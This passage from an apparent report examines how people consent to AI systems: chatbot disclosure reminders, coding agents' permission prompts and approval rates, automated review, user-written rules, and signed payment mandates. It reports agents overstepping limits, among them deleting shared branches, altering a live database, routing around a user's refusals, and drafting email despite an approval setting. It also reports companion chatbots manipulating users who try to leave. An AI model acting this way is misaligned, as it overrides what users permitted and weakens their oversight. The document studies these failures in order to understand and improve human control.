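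In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), using a companion chatbot over 21 days had no significant effect on people's social health overall, but participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. If reminders made a chatbot seem less human, they might reduce those effects, including any good ones. The trial did not test this, and neither did *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week experiment with 981 people that varied the chatbot's voice and the type of conversation.

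Researchers could use Rhode Island's law to find out by comparing users there with users in neighbouring Massachusetts, which is not among the twelve states, before and after 1 January 2027. The comparison would fail if companies found it easier to show the same notices everywhere, so a trial inside one app would be better. The operator could show every user the legally required reminders and give a random half additional reminders after each half-hour of use.

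### When the only choice is to leave

Suppose the reminder works, and Felix remembers that he is talking to a program and wonders whether he wants to go on. The notice gives him nothing to refuse, so his only choices are to close the app and lose the company he came for, or to continue on the same terms as before.

The operator also has some influence over how easily Felix leaves. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports an experiment in which a chatbot answered people's goodbyes either neutrally or with one of five manipulative tactics. When it pressed people emotionally to respond, they stayed another 55 seconds on average and sent one or two more messages, significantly more than after a neutral reply. The average effect was small and the results varied widely, so many people may have left at once. But a single such reply could undo a reminder that had just persuaded Felix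 to stop. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks. New York's three-hour rule gives adults no such protection.

New York has also gone beyond reminders for children. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports that a law signed in October requires companies to block harmful features for users under 18, such as a chatbot pretending to be a friend. Like California's time limits, this protects a child who ignores every notice. It does so by taking away some of the child's choices, which is easier to justify for a twelve-year-old than for Felix.

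The reminder could instead give adults more choices. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, recommends letting users delete the chatbot's memories, reset the relationship, set boundaries, or leave without guilt or pressure. If the reminder offered some of these options, Felix could keep the chatbot for company in the evenings but stop it from bringing up his divorce. He would then be making a decision that affected what happened next.

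Without such options, the fact that Felix keeps chatting shows very little about what he accepts. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests that companies may want to disclose even when they think many users already know, because California lets injured users sue. That is sensible legal advice, and the operator's log could show that Felix received 365 notices, but not that he agreed to the company's use of his conversations or to a design that keeps him talking, since no notice asked him about either. The reminder can help his choice more modestly, by correcting any mistake about what he is talking to and by giving him a moment to stop if he already half wanted to.

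## Approval prompts in AI coding agents

Felix can only read the reminder that his chatbot isn't human, but a programmer often has to answer a coding agent's prompts before it can continue. A coding agent is an AI agent that writes software with a programmer's own tools. When told to fix a login page, it reads the project's files, edits some of them, runs commands to test the result, and tries again if the test fails. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31 percent of developers used such agents in 2025 and 59 percent did in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller.

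Coding agents can do much of what their users can do on a computer. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) explains that users rarely list what is off-limits, so an agent has to infer the limits and can finish a task while doing damage the user never authorized. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives examples from the company's log of incidents with its own agents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from the shared copy of a project. In another, an agent tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes both to the model being too eager to help.

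Per-action approval should prevent this kind of overreach, because the user sees each action before it happens. It was the default in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, until August 2026, and users can still choose it.

### What each answer permits

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It can read a project's files without asking.

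Suppose Priya asks the agent to fix a bug, and it tries to run the project's tests. Anthropic's documentation shows the prompt she would get, with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`), and the question "Do you want to proceed?" She can approve, approve and not be asked again, approve and switch to automated review, or refuse.

A plain yes permits the command once. With "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the permission in the project's settings. If Priya gives that answer for `npm test`, it covers the command with anything typed after it, in every later session on that project. A similar-looking answer about editing files lasts only until the session ends, according to a table in Anthropic's documentation.

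Claude Code offers a lasting permission only when the prompt can show everything the permission would allow. This is a good rule, but it applies to a command's wording, and the same command can do different things later. `npm test` runs whatever tests the project contains when it is called. Priya has seen today's tests, but next year's may do things she would want to know about. She would see no prompt before they ran, whereas Chloe at least had a file name on her screen that she could have noticed.

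Even a single approval can cover more than the person knows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a script can look routine whatever the script contains. Because the study covers only reports of damage, it doesn't measure how often prompts prevented it.

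### Why a 97 percent approval rate proves little

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure had reached 97 percent by August, which means the refusal rate had more than halved. Users may have become less careful, or the new models Anthropic had released in the meantime may have proposed fewer bad commands.

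Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate is weak evidence for it, because most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, and approving a safe command is the right decision. Windows users approved about nine in ten security prompts, and that rate was hard to interpret for the same reason.

Suppose four developers each get 1,000 prompts, and 10 of the commands would do serious damage.

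| What the developer does | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, refuses only the dangerous commands | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99% |
| Reads everything, also refuses 20 harmless commands as unnecessary | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Reads nothing, refuses 30 commands at random | 0.3 of 10 on average | 29.7 of 990 on average | 97% |
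| Reads nothing, approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 100% |

The approval rates of a perfectly attentive developer and a completely inattentive one can differ by just one percentage point. Two of these developers have the same 97 percent approval rate as Claude Code's users, but one stops every dangerous command and the other stops almost none. To tell them apart, Anthropic would need to know which commands they refused, or show them a command that any attentive person should refuse.

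Claude Code can also present a plan for approval, and users reject 39 percent of these, 13 times the rate for single commands. So they haven't got into the habit of approving whatever the agent proposes. A plan comes closer to Richards and Hartzog's conditions for good consent, because it appears less often and describes something the user cares about. But people also have more reasons to reject a plan. They may send back a whole plan because they want one step changed, whereas they usually have little reason to object to a command that runs the tests. The gap therefore suggests that people look harder at plans, but it doesn't show how closely they look at commands.

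Approval rates also leave out people who have arranged not to be asked. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off all the prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. Some of these users may have been working where the agent could do no harm, while others may just have wanted the prompts to go away, like some participants in *Options, Not Clicks* who chose "Always Allow" for that reason.

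### One dangerous command

Anthropic then tested whether people would reject a dangerous command, which an approval rate can't measure. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers to work in an environment built for the study. They knew it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt would not run the dangerous command, because only the text had changed.

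The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated review, in which a model allows or blocks each action. The review blocked 937, or 89 percent.

| | Review blocked the command | Review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

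Testers were more likely to miss a dangerous command if the software review had missed it too. They refused 15 percent of the dangerous commands that the review blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed. If the two kinds of mistake had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the review's 116 misses, but they caught 6. Some commands were probably harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous. Adding these testers as a second check after the review would have cut the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0 to 10.4 percent.

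The share of dangerous commands a reviewer catches is only half of their performance, since someone who refused every command would catch 100 percent of the dangerous ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. If they refused hardly any, most of the testers were simply approving what they were shown.

The result is still much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because here the right answer was no. However, 13.6 percent doesn't estimate how often developers stop dangerous commands in their own work. The testers had no project of their own at stake and may have assumed that the test environment contained nothing worth protecting, which would make approving a destructive command reasonable. On their own computers, they would also have known their files well enough to notice when a command didn't belong. But people often try harder when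 they know someone is evaluating them, and an employee with a deadline may read less than a paid tester does.

The testers' background also matters, because someone who rarely types commands might not recognise a dangerous one even after reading it twice. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its article but developers in the chart's caption, as transcribed by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, readily accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep themselves safe, though he notes that the automated review would also have let 11 percent of the commands through.

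Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it was about to make automated review the default. A fairer test would use people's own projects. With volunteers' permission, a company could show them a fake dangerous command at a random moment in the next few months and tell them straight afterwards what they had approved.

### How much repetition explains

The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated review blocked about the same share throughout, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise as dangerous.

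This large decline looks like the one in the experiments on computer warnings. The testers lost about 70 percent of their already low vigilance, but the decline accounts for few of their mistakes. If they had kept refusing at the early rate of 17 percent, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, a gain of 36 out of the 910 they approved. Most of them missed the command even when they had seen few prompts that day.

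Part of the decline may have a cause other than repetition. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the people who saw that prompt after 50 others may have differed from those who saw it after five. Someone who approves everything instantly gets through 50 prompts quickly, while someone who reads each one may finish the session before seeing that many. The late group would then contain more people who had never read the prompts, and the refusal rate would fall even if nobody became less attentive.

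Much of the effect of repetition may also have set in before the study began, since the testers had presumably already dismissed thousands of other dialogs. The experiment can't separate this from other explanations, such as that the testers trusted the agent or didn't know what the command did.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, by scalex.dev, reports on more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some were dangerous. The average player caught two-thirds of the threats. Players missed 11.7 percent of the most obviously destructive commands, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86.4 percent of commands that the company considered clearly dangerous. The commands were not the same, and people who choose to play such a game probably know more about the subject than most. Even so, the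 difference suggests that many people can recognise a destructive command when they expect one.

About a third of the commands in the game were threats, so players had good reason to expect one, but this also made them suspicious of harmless commands. Forty-five percent of them blocked a routine command that clears out old build files, and only about one in five caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. If the developer with 1,000 prompts and 10 dangerous commands did as well as those players, they might refuse as many as 198 harmless commands to stop all 10, and each refusal would hold up their own work. People whose prompts are nearly always harmless have a reason to relax, and then they aren't looking for the rare dangerous command when it comes.

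### Why developers stop reading

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 to find out how people explain their own answers to permission requests. In the survey, where 107 people answered the questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

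One reason was the number of requests. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," said one interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. Another felt that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Deadlines made it worse. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something reported reading nothing at all.

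Others paid less attention because they had confined the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer from which it can't reach anything else. Someone who first makes sure that the agent can't touch anything valuable, and then approves whatever it asks, is carrying out an earlier decision, as Asha did with her invoices. This is different from approving everything on an unprotected computer because the workday is almost over, which involves no such decision.

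A sandbox can also reduce the number of requests. Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that permission prompts fell by 84 percent when it added one to Claude Code. Anthropic doesn't say whether people read the remaining prompts more closely. It would be unwise to assume so, because Vista's users did not start refusing more often when their prompts became rarer.

In the survey, 77 percent of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64 percent said the same of unexpected requests. Saving attention for these requests would be a sensible way to deal with hundreds of prompts, but someone who has stopped reading won't notice that a request is unexpected. Anthropic's testers were different people in an artificial setting, but their results suggest that practitioners overestimate how carefully they check.

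Wu and colleagues also found that developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review approval prompts carefully. They surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or opening sensitive files. Sixty-four percent often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67 percent among the rest, which was not a reliable difference. Reading the code can't replace reading the prompts, because a command that deletes a customer's data may leave no trace in the code.

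Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more problems and review less carefully. The survey can't show what causes the difference, but it casts doubt on whether more warnings about agents would alone lead people to read the prompts.

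Developers watch their agents more for work that strays from the task than for dangerous commands. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65 percent mentioned an agent that had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51 percent mentioned one that had changed more than they asked. Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command. This fits the high rejection rate for plans. People want a say in what the agent is trying to do, but each prompt covers only one command, often without showing how it serves the task.

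Salerno and colleagues also conclude that repeated approvals alone are not evidence that a user wants a system to make the same decision for them in future. This matters for any system that learns from its user's past answers. Someone who has pressed "Allow" fifty times may have done so from habit, fatigue or hurry. Those presses show what the person permitted on fifty occasions, and treating them as standing permission would credit the person with a decision they never made.

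### When the agent carries on after a no

Even someone who reads a prompt and refuses may find that the refusal makes no difference. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees was debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do".

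Salerno and colleagues point out that the agent had not necessarily broken any rule. When a user refuses one step, coding agents look for another way to finish the task, which is often what the user wants. The interviewee was troubled because they could not tell whether the new route respected the limit they had tried to set.

Suppose Priya asks an agent to free up space on her computer, and refuses when it proposes deleting a folder of old recordings. The agent respects her answer if it clears out temporary files instead, but not if it deletes the same recordings with a different command. Similarly, a doctor whose patient refuses a drug may suggest another treatment but may not secretly give the patient the same drug.

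According to Anthropic's documentation, answering a Claude Code approval prompt with a bare "No" normally makes the agent stop and wait. If the user adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and keeps working. Either way, the refused command does not run, because the software around the model enforces the answer. The comment, like any other instruction, influences what the model tries next but blocks nothing. Priya can be sure that her refusal stopped that command, but not that the agent will follow "keep the recordings" in the rest of its work.

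Priya is better off if each new attempt brings a new prompt, since she can refuse again. But then she has the same problem as Dana with her cookie banners. If Priya has a 90 percent chance of refusing each time, and the agent proposes the same deletion in five different ways, she would lose the recordings about two times in five, even though she opposed deleting them throughout. If an earlier permission covers the new attempt, she won't see a prompt and may not find out until the recordings are gone.

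A user who says yes may also permit more than they want done. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. It had stayed within its permissions, and a record of consent would correctly show that the user had allowed access to all those files, but the user had never asked for the extra changes.

People can also keep control without relying on prompts. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often. An interruption stops the whole course of action, not just one command. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69 percent said they interrupt, redirect or stop their agents. Interrupting works only if the user is watching and understands what they see, and it comes too late for an irreversible deletion.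 Backups help with that, which is why one interviewee relied on them.

So a refusal that blocks only one command gives the user some control, but probably less than they think. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people choose between refusing an action and ruling out a whole approach. Priya could then press either "not this way" or "leave the recordings alone". The second answer would be harder to enforce. Ordinary software can block a command by matching its text, but a person or a model has to judge whether a different command would have the same result. If Priya doesn't want to make that judgement at every step, she has to leave it to a model, and whether her refusal holds will depend on how well the model understands what she meant.

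## Permission given in advance: standing rules, automated review and signed mandates

Priya could settle some of these questions before the agent starts work. She could write a standing permission ("you may tidy the downloads folder") or a prohibition ("never delete recordings"), or she could let a model review each action for her. For a purchase, she could sign a document specifying what the agent may buy. All of these reduce the number of prompts, but something still has to decide whether each action falls within what she allowed.

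### Who writes the rule and who applies it

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June and compared them with 21 proposed systems for letting users limit an agent. They looked at how a user states a rule, how the system turns the rule into something it can check, and what enforces it.

To apply Priya's ban on deleting recordings, the system has to determine whether voice memos are recordings and whether moving them to a bin that empties automatically counts as deleting them. Ordinary code gives the same result every time, but someone has to define the rule precisely first. A model can apply the rule as Priya wrote it, but its result may differ on another day, and a hidden instruction on a web page could lead it to the wrong one.

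Six of the 21 proposals let users write rules in everyday language, and five predict the rules from the user's request and its context, so the user writes none. Eleven define rules formally, and twelve enforce them predictably, through ordinary code or by asking the user. None of the 21 has both formal rules and predictable enforcement while requiring little effort from users.

Only six proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Another two adjust their rules to the user's past answers but don't let users undo the adjustment. A permission that nobody can take back falls well short of a patient's consent to a course of eye injections, which the patient can stop at any point.

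The commercial agents mostly did better at letting users change their minds, but they relied heavily on frequent prompts or on a model whose decisions users could hardly see.

| Agent | Who decided on an action | What the user could change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | The user, or sometimes a model without telling the user | Each permission, but not whether a model sometimes decided |
| Claude Cowork (works on the user's files) | The user | Could grant access to a folder, but not revoke it within that session |
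| Codex | The user, or a model if the user switched this on | Automated review for the whole session, but not for single tools |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | The user, for every action that needed permission | Could not approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | The agent | Nothing |

The Claude chatbot's behaviour is the most troubling for consent. Michael and Roesner chose the setting "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but Claude created a draft without asking. When they asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. Someone who chooses that setting has decided to be asked, and would reasonably assume, if no prompt appeared, that nothing had happened. A draft does little harm, though, and the request may well have implied one.

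### Automated review becomes the default

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It had made the same change in Claude Code in August. When the review blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to proceed. Administrators on the Enterprise plan will get an email before the default changes for their organisations.

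Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes that users of the browser extension can choose from: approving each action, automated review, and skipping all checks.

Claude Code also goes back to asking the user if the review blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This is a sensible use of prompts because they appear when something unusual is happening. The review is meant never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to switch out of automated review or run the command themselves.

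According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5 percent allow any command and another 43 percent have rules that are nearly as broad, such as one allowing any code written in Python. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, but very broad permissions are evidently common. Automated review ignores such rules because they would otherwise let almost everything bypass it.

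Anthropic compared manual approval with automated review in real work by re-examining sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated review. This favours automated review, but users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. A model graded the sessions, and the figures leave out every session that Anthropic's systems didn't flag.

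### An experiment with people's own rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people without software backgrounds are better protected when they write the rules themselves. In the experiment, 113 Americans supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and trip planning. The assistant proposed 18 actions, each described in plain language. Eleven were needed for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages, or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

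One group approved or refused every action. A second group had automated review. A model had sorted the actions beforehand, letting eight run and sending ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set four standing rules, choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fitted none of these categories and ran automatically.

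| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time on prompts and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Standing rules cut the number of prompts but gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for the different actions and their order, Yan found that the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. The difference from automated review was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not reliably save time, because people had to write them first, though this setup time would matter less over many days.

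Yan added 19 people to the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. Leaving them out widens the gap with per-action approval to 25.0 points, so they don't explain the result.

The rules protected people so little because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. When prompted, people mostly said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under standing rules, a person had approved 133 and 15 ran automatically.

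The approval rate may be high partly because people who chose "never" weren't asked, which left the more permissive participants to answer. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if every action that produced no prompt counts as a refusal, the 133 approvals are 54 percent of all 245 overreach actions in that group, compared with 40 percent under per-action approval. Perhaps people who had just written rules assumed the rules had already dealt with anything dangerous. Yan's experiment can't test this, because it didn't separate writing rules from the other differences between the designs.

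Approving overreach wasn't necessarily a mistake either. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't require it, and people may welcome something they didn't ask for. Of those who answered every prompt, 88 percent consented to the assistant calling the airport to confirm the flight. An assistant that didn't offer to call would have served them worse.

Participants' earlier answers are better evidence of a problem. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked them how the assistant should handle similar actions. In the standing-rules group, 56 overreach prompts concerned something the participant had said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds on seeing the details, since $12 for travel insurance can look reasonable. Others may simply have gone along with the assistant.

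Participants could have avoided some of this with firmer rules. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 chose it. They couldn't have known in advance that both would be overreach, and many people would want an assistant to look at their bank account at other times. Like people using meta consent for research, the participants had to decide about cases that nobody had described.

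The experiment assigned every action to a category beforehand, but a real product would have to recognise which rule applies. Yan built a classifier to do this from the descriptions of 120 software tools, then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules failed to stop 14 percent of the tools they should have covered, so they would probably protect people less in practice than in the experiment.

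The experiment also did not test automated review as Anthropic now uses it. Yan's model could only allow an action or pass it to the user, so only users blocked actions in that group.

### Why these participants refused more often

Under per-action approval, Yan's participants stopped about 60 percent of overreach, whereas the paid testers in Anthropic's coding experiment stopped 14 percent of dangerous commands. The contrast is greater than it looks, because some of the overreach was harmless. No experiment has compared the two settings directly, so the reasons for the difference are partly guesswork.

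The number of prompts probably explains a little of the difference. Yan's participants answered 18, while some of the coding testers had seen 50 or more before the dangerous one. But those testers did poorly even early in their sessions, and in Yan's experiment the people with the most prompts blocked the most overreach, so fewer prompts alone don't make people careful.

Plain wording may matter much more. Anyone can understand "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", but some people may not understand the equivalent shell command. This effect is plausible but untested, since all of Yan's participants saw the plain version. An experiment could test it by showing half of a group the command and the other half a plain description of what it does.

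Bad actions were also far more common in Yan's study. They made up 7 of the 18 prompts (39 percent) under per-action approval, but only one prompt in each coding session. Seeing bad actions more often may have kept people alert, but Yan's results don't support this idea. The share of bad actions was higher under standing rules (about 52 percent) and automated review (70 percent), yet people refused most often under per-action approval. All three shares are high, so the effect of making bad actions rare remains untested.

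The participants differed too. Yan excluded people who work in the software industry, but that probably didn't make the participants better at spotting overreach. Their instructions may have mattered more. Yan told them to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", whereas the coding testers had programming to do and the prompts interrupted it. Yan's participants also lost nothing by refusing a lounge pass, while a tester who refused a command might have held up the work. Nobody has tested either explanation, but if both are right, people who are busy with something else will do worse than Yan's participants did, even with plainly worded prompts.

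### Reusing a yes within limits

Yan's participants mostly avoided committing themselves, while many of Anthropic's users allow nearly everything. ConLeash, the experimental permission system described in *Options, Not Clicks*, is meant for people who want something in between. If an agent asks to search a file for prices, the user can allow it to search either that file alone or the whole folder. ConLeash then applies the permission to later actions if they stay within that file or folder, send information no further, involve nothing more sensitive, and have no additional effects. Permission to search a folder doesn't allow the agent to delete it.

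A standing rule could have helped Chloe, who approved a payroll file after approving forty-nine invoices. She could have allowed the agent to send anything in her invoices folder to the bookkeeper without asking. If she kept the payroll file elsewhere, the agent's request to send it would have been the first prompt she had seen in weeks.

Sixteen people tried ConLeash, each doing three tasks with it and three with ordinary prompts that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". They gave a lasting permission in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3 percent with the ordinary prompts. Under ConLeash, 41.9 percent of the agent's actions needed no prompt because an existing permission covered them. Fifteen of the sixteen preferred ConLeash, and they were more confident that they knew what they had permitted.

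The low figure for ordinary prompts is odd, because most of these people had said they used "Always Allow" to make prompts go away. They were probably more careful in the study than they are at work. The results show that people will use narrower permissions when a prompt offers them, but don't show that people refuse when the agent later crosses a boundary. If they behave like Yan's participants, they will often approve the crossing.

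In three more tasks, participants wrote a prohibition in their own words, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions correctly, and the failures came from vague rules such as "don't touch my photos". People may find it easier to commit to a ban on sending one document than to a ban on all access to private information. That would explain why so few of Yan's participants chose "never", but participants in the ConLeash study were asked to write a rule, so the study can't show how many would have done so unprompted.

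The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions and counted 291 occasions when an agent went beyond what the user had permitted. ConLeash detected 278 of them, while Claude Code's automated review stopped 6. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, which the review allowed as an ordinary operation on local files. The comparison favours ConLeash because its designers defined the boundaries. They also acknowledge that the review is meant to catch dangerous actions, whereas ConLeash looks for any action the user hasn't permitted, even if it is safe.

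ConLeash depends on a model to describe each action before ordinary code compares it with the rules, and this step took 4.69 seconds per action. ConLeash also can't yet express a time limit, such as "allow for today".

### Predicting the user's answer

Another way to reduce prompts is to predict what the user would say. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 Americans which personal data an imagined assistant could share with various services. They could answer yes or no, and choose whether the assistant should apply that answer in future or ask again.

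The researchers then built a model that predicts a person's answers from their earlier ones and from those of similar people. Its predictions were right 85.1 percent of the time. When it was limited to confident predictions, which left other requests undecided, accuracy rose to 94.4 percent. For someone with no earlier answers, accuracy was 66.9 percent, but answers about just one to four tasks improved it substantially.

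If someone's agent needed data 40 times a day, an accuracy of 85 percent would mean about six wrong answers daily. A wrongly refused request is a nuisance that the user will probably notice, but a wrongly approved one may give a stranger someone's medical history without that person ever finding out.

An accurate prediction can also lead to bad decisions for someone, because the answers the model learns from may be poor. In some questions, the imagined assistant asked for data the task didn't need. When participants wrongly believed the data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78 percent of the time. Only 18.7 percent of participants gave suitable answers for at least 90 percent of the data they were asked about. A model that learned from such answers would share too much on their behalf, and the record would show that it was following their preferences.

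Even a perfect prediction would not be consent. A surgeon who knows a patient well enough to be certain she would agree to an operation still has to ask her. The prediction could be more useful as a suggestion. After Ben's fiftieth yes, the agent might ask whether he wants to allow all invoices to this bookkeeper from now on. Unlike the fifty identical prompts, that question would at least give him a reason to think about it once.

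### Signed mandates for purchases

When an agent spends money, the shop and the bank also need to know whether the buyer agreed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles this with mandates, which are digital documents signed so that any later change can be detected. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, more than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard and PayPal. Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* treats it as a starting point to evaluate and develop further, alongside a proposal from Mastercard.

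The original version of AP2 had separate mandates for the user's intention, the basket and the payment. The published specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, replaces these with two. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the bank or payment company what the agent may pay. What the user signs depends on whether they are present when the agent makes the purchase.

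If Priya is present, the agent fills a basket and the shop signs it, fixing the contents and the price. A screen run by ordinary code, not by a language model, then shows her the purchase. She confirms it, for example with a fingerprint, and this creates a signature on both mandates. The signature covers only that basket.

A user who is going to be away can sign conditions in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000 in total. The agent repeats back what it understands, and the user approves the conditions. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it signs for that purchase with its own key. The shop and the payment company check that the purchase meets the conditions before they accept it. The specification recommends that the conditions expire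 as soon as the task allows, and a shop that is unsure can require the user to come back and confirm.

The signature would be good evidence in a dispute. Suppose the agent pays $980 for two seats behind a pillar. The mandates and receipts could prove which conditions the person signed, that nobody altered them afterwards, and that the purchase met them. Most consent records can prove much less, because a log entry marked "approved" often doesn't include what the person approved.

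But the evidence is reliable only if the conditions match what Priya wanted. Version 0.2 defines two kinds of condition for the basket, a list of allowed shops and a list of acceptable items. "Close to the main stage" would have to become a list of particular tickets, unless a developer added a new kind of condition. If the agent left out that requirement and Priya didn't notice, the signature would still show that she had authorised the purchase, even though it wasn't what she had asked for.

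A signature also can't show that the user read what was on the screen, although according to AP2, verified mandates can serve as evidence of what the user saw. Someone who buys groceries through an agent every week could press the fingerprint sensor as habitually as others accept cookies on websites, without looking at the conditions displayed.

The protocol allows the signing key to belong to the company that provides the agent. In that case, the signature proves that the company vouched for the user's agreement, so it is only as trustworthy as the company's procedure for getting that agreement. If Sharp HealthCare's note-taker really did add "consented" to charts automatically, signing those notes would have protected them from tampering but would not have made them accurate.

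AP2 also leaves open who bears the loss in a dispute. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how to use the mandates with a related shopping standard, says that the checkout mandate "protects business" and the payment mandate "protects funds". If a buyer receives the wrong tickets, the best evidence may therefore help the shop.

### Can someone else's yes be yours?

A signed mandate sets limits that the user could have read. Automated review delegates more, because a model evaluates actions that the user may never have thought about. People disagree about whether this respects the user's agency or ends their consent to particular acts.

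Defenders can point out that people exercise their autonomy by delegating. A woman who tells her lawyer to handle the sale of her house doesn't want to approve every letter. Faden and Beauchamp accept that an authorisation can cover anything within general guidelines. If Priya turns on automated review so that she can concentrate on the agent's plan, she has decided which choices deserve her attention. She may also get more of what she wants, since the coding testers stopped so few dangerous commands.

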